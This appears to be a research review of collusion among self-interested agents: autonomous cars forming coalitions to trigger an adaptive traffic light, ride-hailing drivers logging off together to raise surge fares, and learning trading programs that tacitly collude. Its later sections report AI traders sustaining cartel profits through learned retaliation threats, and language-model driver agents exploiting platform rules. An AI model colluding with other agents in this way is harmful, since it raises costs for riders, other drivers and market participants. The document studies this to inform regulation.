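| Cars on Route 1 | Car 0 | Car 1 | Car 5 | Car 6 | Car 7 | Average, ten autonomous cars |
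|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 58 | 59 | 59 | 51 | 48.3 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 77 | 52 | 52 | 57 | 59 | 56.6 |
| 1, 5, 6, 7 | 77 | 52 | 53 | 57 | 52 | 55.8 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6, 7 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 57 | 71 | 55.1 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 57 | 60 | 54.4 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6 and human driver 13 | 54 | 57 | 52 | 56 | 60 | 59.9 |

Cars 1, 5 and 6 save a total of 15 seconds. The other seven autonomous cars lose a total of 98 seconds, including 50 lost by car 0. Psarou and colleagues put the average slowdown at about 30 per cent, slightly more for human drivers than for autonomous cars. However, their table shows a slowdown of only 17 per cent for the autonomous cars, which contradicts this.

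A company that owned all ten autonomous cars and wanted the lowest average time would avoid this coalition, because it raises that average. The coalition makes sense for three separate owners, or for a company that sells faster trips to a few customers. Psarou and colleagues warn that paid membership would raise questions about fair access to public roads.

### When a group can upset an equilibrium

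The starting point is a Nash equilibrium, but this only means that no car gains by switching alone. A strong equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1959, also rules out gains for groups. Let T_i(C) be the travel time of car i when the cars in group C take Route 1 and all others take Route 0. The state in which everyone takes Route 0 is a strong equilibrium if there is no group C for which

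T_i(C) < T_i(∅) for every car i in C

where ∅ means that nobody takes Route 1. Cars 1 and 5 form such a group, so the equilibrium is not strong. The definition requires every member to gain, which suits this case because a car that saves time cannot pass some of it to a partner that loses time.

Psarou and colleagues found the pair by simulating all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of dividing the autonomous cars between the routes. The number doubles with every additional car, so 40 cars would need about 1.1 trillion simulations.

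No such group can exist if the light's timings are fixed. If a group did gain by moving to the empty Route 1, its last car to pass through would have been at least as fast switching alone, because no cars would have been ahead of it. That car would therefore have gained by switching alone, which contradicts the Nash equilibrium. This argument assumes that having fewer cars on Route 0 doesn't help the cars on Route 1. With an adaptive light, the argument fails because additional cars can make a road faster.

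Coalitions were possible in 244 combinations of signal timings, thresholds and numbers of cars, so the example does not depend on one precise setting. However, every combination used the same two-route network and a light that switches between two timings.

### Outsiders who join

A coalition is internally stable if no member would be faster after leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would be faster after joining:

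T_i(C) ≤ T_i(C without i) for every member i

T_j(C) ≤ T_j(C with j) for every outsider j

If both conditions hold, the coalition is at a Nash equilibrium.

The coalition of cars 1, 5 and 6 is not externally stable, because car 7 would cut its time from 59 to 52 seconds by joining, and car 0 from 77 to 53. The members cannot keep either of them off a public road. But if both join, car 7 needs 71 seconds and does better by returning to Route 0. This leaves cars 0, 1, 5 and 6 in the coalition, and no autonomous car then gains by switching. Human driver 13 still gains by moving to Route 1, and the coalition remains stable after that move.

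As more cars join, the founders lose some of the time they had saved. Car 1 saved six seconds in the original coalition of three but saves only one at the end. Car 0 joins only to reduce its delay, and its trip still takes twice as long as it did before the coalition formed. The autonomous cars' trips are now 24 per cent longer on average than at the start.

The outcome also depends on whom the founders invite. If cars 0 and 4 join the original pair instead of car 6, the coalition settles at cars 0, 1, 4 and 5. Psarou and colleagues label both four-car coalitions as strong equilibria in their figures, but they do not formally claim this in the text. They also did not search again for new groups that might break up these coalitions.

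### A leader that knows the rule

These cars do not have to learn a hidden policy. One car acts as leader, and Psarou and colleagues assume that it knows every car's travel time for every combination of routes. It also needs to know the other cars' departure times and destinations and how the traffic light is controlled. Psarou and colleagues suggest that a large fleet operator such as Waymo could calculate all this in overnight simulations.

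Knowing the rule matters more here than it did for the vehicles that simply claimed to be ten cars. If the leader believed that two cars would trigger the longer green when the light required three, cars 1 and 5 would take the longer route and gain nothing.

The members also have to wait a day for the benefit, because the light adjusts overnight. On the first day they use Route 1 with the short green, and by the argument about fixed timings, at least one of them is no faster than before.

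This delay would make the coalition hard to discover by trial and error. Suppose cars 1 and 5 each try Route 1 on a random 5 per cent of days. The chance that both do so on two particular days in a row is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. Other cars' experiments could also trigger the longer green, but a learner would then struggle to work out why Route 1 had become faster.

### Six rewards for a learning fleet

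In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) trained autonomous cars to choose routes, with each car learning separately. They simulated 1,200 human drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör, with three possible routes for each trip. After 1,000 simulated days, they replaced 377 of the drivers with deep Q-learners, which use a neural network instead of a table of Q-values.

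The cars learned for 3,000 days while the human drivers kept their habits, and then both groups adapted to each other for 2,000 more. The cars could not communicate, but each saw which routes other vehicles making the same trip had recently chosen. Akman and colleagues gave the whole fleet one type of reward at a time and averaged the results of three runs. In the table, a minus sign means a shorter travel time than before the self-driving cars arrived.

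| Reward | What each car tries to minimise | Autonomous cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own time | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Collaborative | Its own time and the fleet's average, equally | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Competitive | Twice its own time, minus the human average | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Social | Its own time and everyone's average, equally | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
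| Altruistic | Everyone's average | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious | Minus the human average | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The four rewards that include a car's own time had almost the same effect. With each, the cars crowded onto the best routes and pushed some human drivers onto worse ones. A likely reason is that a car can hardly detect its own effect on an average over many vehicles (the credit assignment problem), so a collaborative car learns mostly from its own time, as a selfish one does.

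The altruistic cars learned only from such an average, and they lengthened the travel time they were supposed to shorten. Human drivers saved a little time, but the overall average would have been lower if the cars had kept to the habits of the drivers they replaced. The malicious cars slowed down the human drivers, but slowed themselves down far more. Some took the longest route, probably because its traffic has priority at a junction near the destination and can hold up the other roads.

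The self-interested cars' gains are not clear evidence of collusion. The simulated human drivers choose with some randomness and sometimes take a slower route, so a car can gain by taking slower routes less often.

The advantage of belonging to a fleet may also depend on the fleet's size. In *RouteRL*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated traffic in Manhattan and found that autonomous cars had shorter average trips than human drivers under every reward tested. This advantage shrank when the autonomous cars' share of traffic rose from 12.5 to 20 per cent. Competition between fleet members could explain this, as with the misreporting vehicles. But the advantage is measured relative to human drivers on the same roads, so the result does not show whether the fleet's own trips became longer.

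### Learning that does not settle

Standard algorithms can fail at a much easier task than forming a coalition. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) had 22 cars choose between a short route without priority and a longer one with priority. If all the cars take the short route, they average 53.1 seconds and none gains by switching. A single learner among human drivers quickly found the right route with every algorithm tested.

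With ten learners, five of the seven algorithms were still choosing routes almost at random after about 8,000 days of training, or 22 years of daily commuting. The other two, both versions of PPO, took thousands of days to find the short route. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five learners. Each learner faces a non-stationary problem because the others keep changing their routes.

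The five unsuccessful algorithms slowed the human drivers, who averaged 66 to 72 seconds instead of 53. When the human drivers could change routes too, even the two successful algorithms failed, and the average for all drivers rose to between 70 and 72 seconds, more than the 65.9 seconds they would have averaged if everyone had taken the longer route. Centralised versions of PPO learned faster in some cases, but when they started from the better equilibrium, they ended with an average of 75 seconds.

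Psarou and colleagues argue that companies cannot avoid these delays by training only in simulation, because no existing simulator predicts human route choices accurately enough. Training on real streets would delay everyone who uses them.

### A simple rule beats the learners

Researchers from the same group then built *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 29 real road networks. They tested four algorithms on three of these networks, with 40 per cent autonomous cars and 6,000 days of training. They also tested All-or-Nothing, which involves no learning and sends each car along the route that would be fastest on an empty road. The table gives average travel times in minutes. The last three columns cover only the autonomous cars.

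| Network | All drivers, before autonomous cars | Best learner | All-or-Nothing | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Arnoult | 3.15 | 3.12 | 3.01 | 3.58 |
| Provins | 2.80 | 2.92 | 2.76 | 3.04 |
| Ingolstadt | 4.21 | 4.55 | 4.37 | 4.81 |

The simple rule beat every learner on all three networks. Among the learners, only QMIX, which combines the agents' separate values into a team value, beat the earlier human average, in two of three runs on the smallest network. Training it for 20,000 days did not clearly improve its results. In Ingolstadt, the busiest network, 6,000 days of training took about 152 hours of computing. Even the simple rule did worse there than the human drivers had.

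The human average is only a rough baseline because it includes drivers who never switched to autonomous cars, and their trips may differ in length. The simple rule's lead over the learners does not depend on this average.

### Rewards that count other people's delays

Changing the reward can help the learners settle. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, returned to the network with 22 cars and penalised each autonomous car for the delay it caused to others. To measure this delay, they simulated the same day again without that car. All three algorithms they tested came close to the best solution, in some cases after about 100 days. Counting only the delay to other autonomous cars worked about as well as counting the delay to all other cars.

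On this network, the route that is best for each car is also best for the group, so the penalty encourages the same choices as self-interest. They also tried the penalty on the St. Arnoult network, where the two can conflict. When the penalty counted everyone's delay, the combined travel time of ten autonomous cars fell by about 7 seconds out of 31 minutes, and one car accounted for nearly all of that reduction.

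A larger test followed. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, trained cars for 10,000 days in Ingolstadt and Provins with the reward

r_i = −T_i − β m_i

where T_i is the car's own travel time, m_i is the total delay it causes to all other vehicles, and β sets how much that delay counts. A selfish car has β = 0. At β = 1, the formula is the difference reward described earlier, applied to everyone's total travel time.

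Suppose a fast route saves a car 10 seconds but delays 40 other drivers by 3 seconds each. A selfish car takes it. At β = 0.1, the 120 seconds of delay count as 12, which is more than the 10 seconds saved, so the car prefers the slower route.

In Ingolstadt, with 40 per cent autonomous cars, a selfish fleet shortened its own travel times by 3.7 per cent and lengthened those of human drivers by 1.7 per cent. At β = 0.1, the increase for human drivers fell to 1.1 per cent. Psarou and colleagues report that the autonomous cars also did better at this setting, but the improvement of 0.05 percentage points is far smaller than the variation of about 0.7 points between runs.

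Raising β to 0.2 helped the human drivers by only another 0.1 points, while the fleet lost 1.3 points and drivers as a whole lost 0.5. In theory, larger values up to 1 should bring total travel time closer to its minimum. The losses may have occurred because a sum of small delays to a thousand vehicles is a noisy signal to learn from.

These cars outperformed the human drivers they replaced in Ingolstadt, where every learner in the URB benchmark had failed. The cars trained for longer than those learners, and each saw an estimate of the current travel time on every route instead of only the choices of earlier drivers. The benchmark's learners may therefore have failed partly because they received so little information.

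Measuring every car's effect on others required 4.14 million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues reduced this to about 2.5 million by penalising only the 40 per cent of autonomous cars whose choices seemed to affect traffic most. This kept about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers.

When they penalised only the most influential 10 per cent of cars, those cars were 0.2 per cent slower than the drivers they had replaced, while the selfish cars in the fleet were 4.2 per cent faster. When they penalised a random 10 per cent instead, the penalised cars were 3.5 per cent faster and the selfish ones 3.8 per cent faster. Part of the gap in the first case may therefore come from the kinds of trips that influential cars make. Even so, customers who could choose would have a reason to ask for the selfish setting.

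### Making independent driving unpredictable

A fleet may also try to attract members by making it harder for outsiders to choose a route. *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski, 2026) simulates 200 drivers and two identical routes. The fleets' income depends on how many drivers join. Each day, a fleet can send most of its members down one randomly chosen route and the rest down the other, so independent drivers cannot predict which route will be faster.

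In the model, a route with q cars takes 5 × (1 + (q/100)²) minutes. If 200 cars split evenly between two routes, every trip takes 10 minutes. If 60 cars take one route and 140 the other, the trips take 6.8 and 14.8 minutes, and an independent driver who picks a route at random expects a trip of 10.8 minutes. To a fleet member who finds time in an autonomous car 30 per cent less burdensome than driving, the slow trip feels like 10.4 minutes, so they have no reason to leave the fleet. The fleet can reserve the fast route for the members who like autonomous driving least. But the uneven split raises the average trip from 10 to 12.4 minutes.

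With a single fleet, this strategy attracted more drivers than splitting the traffic evenly, but with two competing fleets the results were mixed. Jamróz and colleagues wrote the routing rules by hand instead of training the fleets to find them. They propose that cities tie part of an operator's income to the average travel time of all drivers, which made the random strategy less attractive. They also note that autonomous fleets in cities such as Los Angeles and Beijing are still too small to affect traffic much.

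## Ride-hailing drivers and a hidden pricing rule

Ride-hailing drivers have formed real coalitions, whereas those described so far exist only in simulations and proofs. When an area has too few available drivers, platforms such as Uber and Lyft add a surge fee to the fare to discourage some riders and attract more drivers. The formula is secret, but drivers have worked out that if they log off together, the platform detects a shortage and raises the fare. They can then log back on and collect the higher fare.

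*Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) cites a 2019 television report from Reagan National Airport in Washington. Drivers there turned off their apps together for a minute or two, several times a night, and came back when the fare had risen. Couriers for the food delivery platform DoorDash reportedly did something similar, declining every job until the pay reached $7.

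### How drivers work out the rule

Much of the learning happens in online forums. Sophos News (2017) describes a study based on interviews with drivers in London and New York and 1,012 blogs on UberPeople.net. One driver wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge." When another warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that Uber already knew, because this happened every week. Uber said the practice was neither widespread nor allowed. Tripathy (2021) reports in *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies* that researchers at the Chinese platform Didi have seen it too.

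*When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) summarises later research on how drivers interpret the platform's rules. Drivers try something, compare the result with what others report, and keep the explanations that seem to work. An analysis of more than a million forum posts found that drivers most want to know the rules for pricing, promotions, routing and trip assignment.

For a joint log-off, drivers only need to know that fares rise when fewer drivers are visible. They don't have to imitate the hidden rule with a surrogate, as the attacker at the Cologne junction did. Drivers at Los Angeles airport discussed staying offline until fares reached 2.5 times the normal level. The app displays the current surge, so a group that has agreed on such a number needs no further messages, though its members still have to trust each other not to log on early.

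### Looking for shortages in the fares

Outsiders cannot see how many drivers are online, so in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020), Schröder, Storch and colleagues looked for signs of joint log-offs in the fares. They recorded about 28 million Uber fare estimates on 137 routes in 59 urban areas between 31 May and 25 June 2019. To get the surge fee, they subtracted the base cost, which depends mainly on trip length and duration, from each estimate.

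At Reagan National, the surge fee stayed high during rush hours. Heavy traffic can explain this without collusion, because each trip takes longer and fewer drivers are free. But between about 7 p.m. and 3 a.m., the fee repeatedly jumped to about $10 and fell back after about 20 minutes.

To test whether arriving passengers caused these jumps, Schröder and colleagues compared the fee with the number of seats on planes that had just landed. The evening correlation (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.31 on the day they examined most closely and at most about 0.39 on other days. The premium service Uber Black had almost no surges at the airport, which is also evidence against a general rush of customers. They concluded that changes in the number of available drivers had caused the evening surges, at least in large part.

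They then searched the other routes for the same pattern. For every minute, they calculated the change in the surge fee as a fraction of the base cost. They left out minutes with no change and modelled the rest as a mixture of two bell curves, a narrow one for slow changes in traffic and rounding errors, and a broad one for surges. On routes with surges, the typical change was about 0.3 per cent per minute for the narrow curve and 5 per cent for the broad one, or 5 and 80 cents on a base fare of $16. The width of the broad curve measures how strong the surges are, and its weight how much they contribute to the price changes.

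Six routes closely resembled the one from Reagan National. Two were in New York and the others in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai. Johannesburg and Brussels had no significant surges, while San Francisco had strong but infrequent ones.

### What the fares cannot prove

Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not directly show drivers caused the surges outside Washington, although they consider it likely. The routes did not fall into clearly separate groups. Los Angeles and Lisbon had similar statistics to Reagan National, but their fares did not show the same frequent strong surges. At railway stations, a full train can produce a real burst of demand.

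A pricing rule can also produce cycles on its own. Yu and colleagues mention a study by Freund and van Ryzin in which a platform switches between a high and a low price, and the number of drivers rises and falls even though the drivers don't act strategically.

Drivers may log off because they planned it together or because each separately decided to wait for a better fare, so proof that they logged off would not prove an agreement. To tell these apart, an investigator would need individual drivers' log-off times and some record of their communication. The television report is direct evidence of coordination at Reagan National, but the case for the other six routes rests on similar prices and incentives.

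### Two drivers and one fare

Schröder and colleagues use a game to explain when logging off pays. Two drivers wait for an average of D riders, where D is between 1 and 2, and each can serve one rider. If S drivers are online and S is less than D, the fare is

base fare + highest surge fee × (D − S)/D

If both drivers stay online, each gets a rider with probability D/2 at the base fare. If only one logs off, the fare rises and the driver who stayed online is certain to get a rider. The other then returns and gets a rider from the remaining demand with probability D − 1. If both log off, the fare reaches its maximum, and they return and share the riders before the platform can lower the fare.

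The table applies these formulas to a base fare of $16. The payoffs are average earnings per driver.

| Riders (D) | Highest surge fee | Both stay online | Online while the other is off | Off while the other is online | Both log off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $8.00 | $16.00 | $0 | $13.00 |
| 1 | $20 | $8.00 | $16.00 | $0 | $18.00 |
| 1.5 | $20 | $12.00 | $22.67 | $11.33 | $27.00 |
| 2 | $20 | $16.00 | $26.00 | $26.00 | $36.00 |

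With one rider and a surge fee of up to $10, the drivers face a prisoner's dilemma, and the only equilibrium is for both to stay online.

A surge fee of up to $20 turns the game into a stag hunt, with one Nash equilibrium where both drivers stay online and another where both log off. If one driver logs off, the other does better by logging off too, earning $18 instead of $16. But a driver who logs off alone loses the only rider, so the drivers have to switch together, like the two cars that had to change routes together to get a longer green light. With 1.5 riders, the risk is much smaller because logging off alone costs a driver only 67 cents.

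With two riders, neither driver can miss out on a fare, so logging off is always worthwhile. High demand therefore removes the competition for fares that could break up the coalition.

These payoffs assume that riders accept any fare. Suppose instead that riders' maximum fares are spread evenly between $16 and $54. If two riders are interested and both drivers log off, an average of 0.95 riders accept the $36 fare, and each driver earns $17.05. If only one driver logs off, that driver earns $12.32 and the other earns $26. The game is a prisoner's dilemma again, and the gain from cooperation has shrunk from $20 to about $1 per driver.

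### Taking turns

Schröder and colleagues also simulated 160 drivers at an airport where two potential riders a minute check the fare. If every driver stays online, about 100 are idle at any time and each driver earns $12 an hour. The surge fee starts when fewer than 60 idle drivers are online. They calculated that the group earns most when about 91 drivers stay offline, which raises average earnings by 20 per cent to $14.39 an hour.

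At any given moment, drivers who are online earn about $33 an hour and those offline earn nothing, so the drivers have to take turns. When the simulated drivers were willing to stay offline for only 20 minutes at a time, the fare no longer stayed near its best level but rose in short, regular spikes like those at Reagan National. The length of the spikes is weak evidence for the model because the researchers chose the 20-minute limit.

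### A stable log-off that makes drivers poorer

Joint log-offs do not always benefit the drivers. Yu and colleagues studied a strategy in which every driver goes offline when the price falls to a lower threshold and returns when it reaches an upper one. In their example, the price that is best for riders and drivers together is 0.8. The drivers log off at 0.3, and the platform raises the price to 0.9. They then all return at once, and the platform lowers the price again to find work for so many drivers.

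This can be a Nash equilibrium. A driver who returns early and alone has to drive far to pick up riders, because no other drivers are there to take the distant ones. A driver who leaves early has to wait longer for the next peak.

The drivers would still be much better off if none of them did it. Their combined payoff per unit of time falls from 0.73 at the steady price to 0.16 in the cycle, because they wait longer and serve many riders after the price has fallen below 0.8. The riders' combined payoff rises from 0.10 to 0.24, because those who get a trip pay less on average, but the model doesn't count the time riders spend waiting for drivers to come back online. Yu and colleagues proved that every stable cycle of this kind lowers the drivers' total payoff if the market is dense enough for pick-up times to be short.

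The two models give different results partly because they start from different prices. The airport simulation starts with too many idle drivers, and its fare never falls below the base fare. Yu and colleagues compare the cycle with a price that already balances riders and drivers, and they let the price fall far below that level.

### Price floors, caps and slower prices

Yu and colleagues propose a price floor. In their example, one driver arrives per unit of time, and 5(1 − p) riders request a trip at price p. At a price of 0.8, riders and drivers arrive at the same rate. In a cycle where the price rises and falls equally fast, drivers are offline half the time, so during the other half they must serve riders twice as fast as they would at 0.8. The price must therefore fall to 0.6 or lower at some point. If the platform sets a floor of 0.65, for example, drivers accumulate and the cycle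 cannot repeat.

The rule of thumb is to set the floor at the price where demand would be double its steady level. The proof covers only strategies with an upper and a lower threshold, so drivers might find a more complicated strategy that works despite the floor. A floor may also not be enough where drivers are plentiful. The base fare in the airport simulation is a floor, and joint log-offs were still profitable.

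A platform could instead raise prices so slowly that waiting offline is not worthwhile. For a driver who makes $20 an hour, a minute of waiting costs about 33 cents, so the fare would have to rise by less than that each minute. Yu and colleagues consider this impractical because the platform could no longer respond quickly to real shortages.

Capping the surge fee may not work either. A lower cap removed the incentive to log off in the two-driver game with one rider, where it turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But in a large group, more drivers can go offline to reach the same fare under a lower cap. Schröder and colleagues also found that when riders are very sensitive to price, a high surge fee drives away so many riders that logging off is unprofitable, and a cap can restore the incentive. They suggest shared rides and better public transport, which would reduce demand or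 give riders an alternative.

### Bonuses and freeze periods

Tripathy assumes that the drivers know the pricing rule and share their earnings equally by taking turns online. A smaller visible fleet makes riders expect longer waits, so if riders are very sensitive to waiting, too many of them give up and the drivers earn no more by hiding. If riders hardly mind waiting, the platform may charge surge fares anyway, or the drivers may lose too many trips to the higher fare. Collusion is therefore most likely when riders are moderately sensitive to waiting. The platform takes a share of the higher fares and sometimes gains as well, which could explain why platforms have not acted more forcefully against collusion.

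One remedy is a bonus for drivers who stay online between trips. Suppose drivers who collude complete 50 trips an hour at $20 each and keep 90 per cent of the fares, or $900. Without collusion, they would complete 100 trips at $10.50 each and keep 80 per cent, or $840. A bonus of 60 cents per trip would make up the difference. The platform would then keep $150 an hour, instead of the $100 it gets when drivers collude.

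The bonus is worthwhile only if honest trips bring in more total revenue than collusive ones, as they do in this example. If drivers get the same share of the fare with and without a surge, this condition never holds when a bonus is needed, because anything that raises drivers' fare income also raises the platform's revenue.

The other remedy is a freeze period, during which a driver who has logged off cannot return. If it is long enough, colluding drivers cannot keep the best number of cars online, and they earn less than they would honestly. A freeze costs the platform nothing directly, but one that is too long also penalises drivers who take an ordinary break. Tripathy therefore recommends the shortest period that works.

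Tripathy takes the pricing rule as given, but *Hiding in plain sight* (Bai, Heese and Tripathy, 2023) studies a platform that anticipates collusion when it sets fares and drivers' pay.

### Showing drivers the rule

European Union law now requires platforms to reveal part of the pricing rule that drivers have been trying to infer. Directive 2024/2831, which member states had until December 2026 to put into national law, covers automated decisions about platform work, including pay. Platforms do not have to publish formulas, but they must tell workers in plain language which main parameters determine these decisions, how important each one is, and how the worker's behaviour affects the decisions.

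Wang and Fielbaum tested what such a disclosure might do. They simulated 500 drivers in Manhattan on a day with 52,461 trip requests, based on taxi records from March 2016. A language model called Jev made each driver's decisions, with instructions to maximise that driver's net income. The drivers received no rules in one condition and six paragraphs of rules, in the detail that the directive requires, in the other. Drivers in both conditions saw the same information about fares, demand and their own recent history.

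The disclosure mainly affected relocation offers, in which the platform pays an idle driver to move to another zone. Wang and Fielbaum compared two policies for making these offers. The reactive policy sends drivers to zones that have just lost requests because no driver was available. The anticipatory policy forecasts demand and pays for a move only if the predicted extra commission exceeds the payment.

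Drivers declined about 80 per cent of offers under either policy without the rules, and about 25 per cent with them. The platform's daily profit fell by 3.7 per cent under the reactive policy, from about $148,000 to $142,600, but was almost unchanged under the anticipatory policy, at about $151,000.

The reactive policy had benefited from drivers not knowing the rules. They often declined a paid offer and then moved on their own, and about 930 such moves a day happened to match the platform's plan. Once they knew the rules, they accepted the offers. Many of these offers came late in the evening and sent drivers to zones where few new requests followed, so the platform paid more without earning more commission.

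Knowing the rules did not help the drivers under the reactive policy either. Each collected about $7 more a day in relocation payments, but their share of the fares fell by about $9. After driving costs, they were $2.80 a day worse off. Under the anticipatory policy, they gained $4.70.

### Drivers without an AI agent

Wang and Fielbaum also mixed AI drivers with compliant ones, who accept every request and offer and never move on their own. The table shows how average daily income differed from that in a fully compliant fleet.

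| AI drivers out of 500 | Policy | Rules | AI drivers | Compliant drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Reactive | Hidden | +$20.80 | −$4.50 |
| 100 | Reactive | Disclosed | +$7.10 | −$2.70 |
| 100 | Anticipatory | Hidden | +$87.10 | +$2.00 |
| 100 | Anticipatory | Disclosed | +$90.40 | +$2.70 |
| 250 | Reactive | Hidden | +$8.10 | −$5.50 |
| 250 | Reactive | Disclosed | +$5.90 | −$6.50 |
| 250 | Anticipatory | Hidden | +$70.60 | +$9.60 |
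| 250 | Anticipatory | Disclosed | +$72.90 | +$2.20 |

Under the reactive policy, the AI drivers gained mostly at the expense of the compliant ones. Under the anticipatory policy, the AI drivers moved out of quiet zones and served riders the platform would otherwise have lost, so both groups gained. Wang and Fielbaum describe this policy as good for everyone. In the evenly split fleet, however, disclosure reduced the compliant drivers' gain from $9.60 to $2.20 and the platform's profit by about $800 a day.

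The effect on profit may also depend on the language model. In a smaller test with ten drivers and the reactive policy, disclosure lowered the platform's profit when Jev made the drivers' decisions and raised it when Claude Haiku 5.5 did. The Manhattan test used only Jev.

The experiment tests disclosure rather than collusion. The agents could not log off, propose a log-off to the others or learn from a previous one. They could not communicate, and their only memory was the last six five-minute price intervals shown in their instructions. Jev correctly answered comprehension questions about how the number of idle drivers affects fares, so it did have the knowledge that the log-offs at Reagan National depend on.

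## Traders and power generators that learn to hold back

Trading programs that each learn only from their own profits can earn about as much as a coalition would, even though they never communicate, unlike the drivers at Reagan National, who agreed to log off together. This looks like tacit collusion. Each program may hold back because cheating would bring retaliation, but it's also possible that all of them have made the same mistake and trade too little. To tell the difference, researchers have to make one program cheat and watch how the others respond.

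### The Kyle market

The economist Albert Kyle published the standard model of trading on private information in 1985. In it, the controller is a market maker who sets one price for everyone. Informed traders know what an asset will be worth, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash.

Let v be the difference between the asset's true value and the value that everyone else expects. Informed trader i sends an order x_i, which is positive for buying and negative for selling, and the noise traders together send a random order u. The market maker sees only the total,

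y = Σ x_i + u

and cannot tell which part of it is informed. A large total suggests good news, so the market maker sets the price at

p = λy

where p, like v, is measured from the expected value, and λ is the price impact of one unit. Trader i earns (v − p)x_i. The traders compete for the gap between the price and the true value, which shrinks with every unit that either of them buys.

Suppose there are two informed traders and λ is fixed. The noise averages zero, so trader 1 expects to earn

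x₁(v − λx₁ − λx₂)

Trader 1's profit is highest where its slope with respect to x₁, v − 2λx₁ − λx₂, is zero. In a Nash equilibrium the corresponding condition holds for trader 2, so both traders order the same amount x, with 3λx = v. Each therefore orders v/(3λ) and earns v²/(9λ).

A cartel, which maximises the traders' joint profit, instead chooses the total order X that makes X(v − λX) as large as possible. That total is v/(2λ), so each trader orders v/(4λ) and earns v²/(8λ), which is 9/8 of the Nash profit. With v = 12 and λ = 1, the average results are:

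| Orders | Price | Trader 1 earns | Trader 2 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 (Nash) | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 and 3 (cartel) | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 4.5 and 3 (trader 1 cheats) | 7.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Cheating earns trader 1 an extra 2.25 in one round. If trader 2 responds by returning to the Nash order forever, trader 1 loses 2 in every later round. Tran and Yu (2026) calculate in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that this threat prevents cheating if the discount factor is above 0.529.

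The cartel gains less if the market maker adjusts λ to the traders' behaviour. When informed traders order less, each unit they order reflects a larger v, which raises the best λ. Noise also makes up more of the total order flow, which lowers the best λ, but the first effect is stronger, so λ rises slightly. By Tran and Yu's formulas, the cartel's advantage over Nash then falls from 12.5 to about 6 per cent, and this extra profit comes from the noise traders rather than from the market maker, as it does when λ is fixed.

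### What the traders know about the pricing rule

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replace the informed traders with Q-learners. Each learner receives the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price as input, but not the pricing rule, the amount of noise, or who else is trading. The market maker also learns, re-estimating the price impact from the last 10,000 rounds, so the hidden policy changes slowly.

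Tran and Yu also tested language models as traders. Their prompt says that a market maker sets the price from the total order flow and that the trader is not told the rule. But it lists the total order flow and the price for past rounds, and dividing the price by the total gives λ. In the sample prompt, a total of 0.87 led to a price of 0.41, so λ is about 0.47.

Noise hides informed trading, but the models made little use of this. When the amount of noise quadruples, a lone trader should quadruple its order. Qwen3-8B raised its order by only about a quarter, and by a third when the prompt stated the pricing rule outright, so the hidden rule was not its main difficulty.

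### Threats carried by the price

Dou and colleagues add investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is below its long-run average. With many such investors and little noise, the price shows fairly clearly how heavily the informed traders traded. Under these conditions, two Q-learners earned about 10 per cent more than at the Nash equilibrium. On a profit index where 0 is Nash and 1 is the cartel, they scored about 0.75.

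To find out why, Dou and colleagues disturbed the noise orders for one round after training. A disturbance of 0.25 per cent of a trader's usual order had no effect on average. Disturbances of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all made the traders order more in the next round, by similar amounts. This is how a trigger strategy works. Traders hold back until the price crosses a threshold, then trade heavily for a while. Here the price had moved by chance, so the traders were punished even though none of them had cheated.

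When Dou and colleagues forced one trader to order more, both traders traded heavily in the next round and lost money. The profit index fell to zero when the traders couldn't see the previous price. These results are good evidence that the threat of retaliation supported the extra profit.

The traders can learn to hold back without reasoning about each other. Early in training they choose at random, and large orders look best because the other trader's order is often small. Both then trade heavily, profits fall, and so do the Q-values of large orders. Eventually small orders look better after a moderate price. When both traders place small orders, the price stays moderate, so they remain in that profitable state. After a sharp price move, large orders still look best, so the traders return to them for a round or two.

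This takes a lot of training. Each of the 1,000 sessions ran until no trader had changed its strategy for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. Dou and colleagues argue that trading firms would do this training in simulated markets.

### Orders abandoned after bad luck

With a thousand times as much noise, a trader could tell little from the price about what the other had done, so threats no longer worked. When one trader was forced to cheat, the other did not respond. The traders still earned more than they would have at the Nash equilibrium.

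Dou and colleagues trace this to a bias in learning. Suppose noise traders buy 6 extra units in the example above, which raises the price by 6. A trader who ordered 4 units earns 24 less than in an average round, and one who ordered 3 earns 18 less. Profits therefore swing more on larger orders. After a very bad result, the learner gives the order a low Q-value and stops choosing it, so the estimate is never corrected. After a very good result, it keeps choosing the order until the estimate comes back down. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, especially on the estimates for large orders.

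Both traders make this mistake, so they both order less and benefit. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the trigger strategies.

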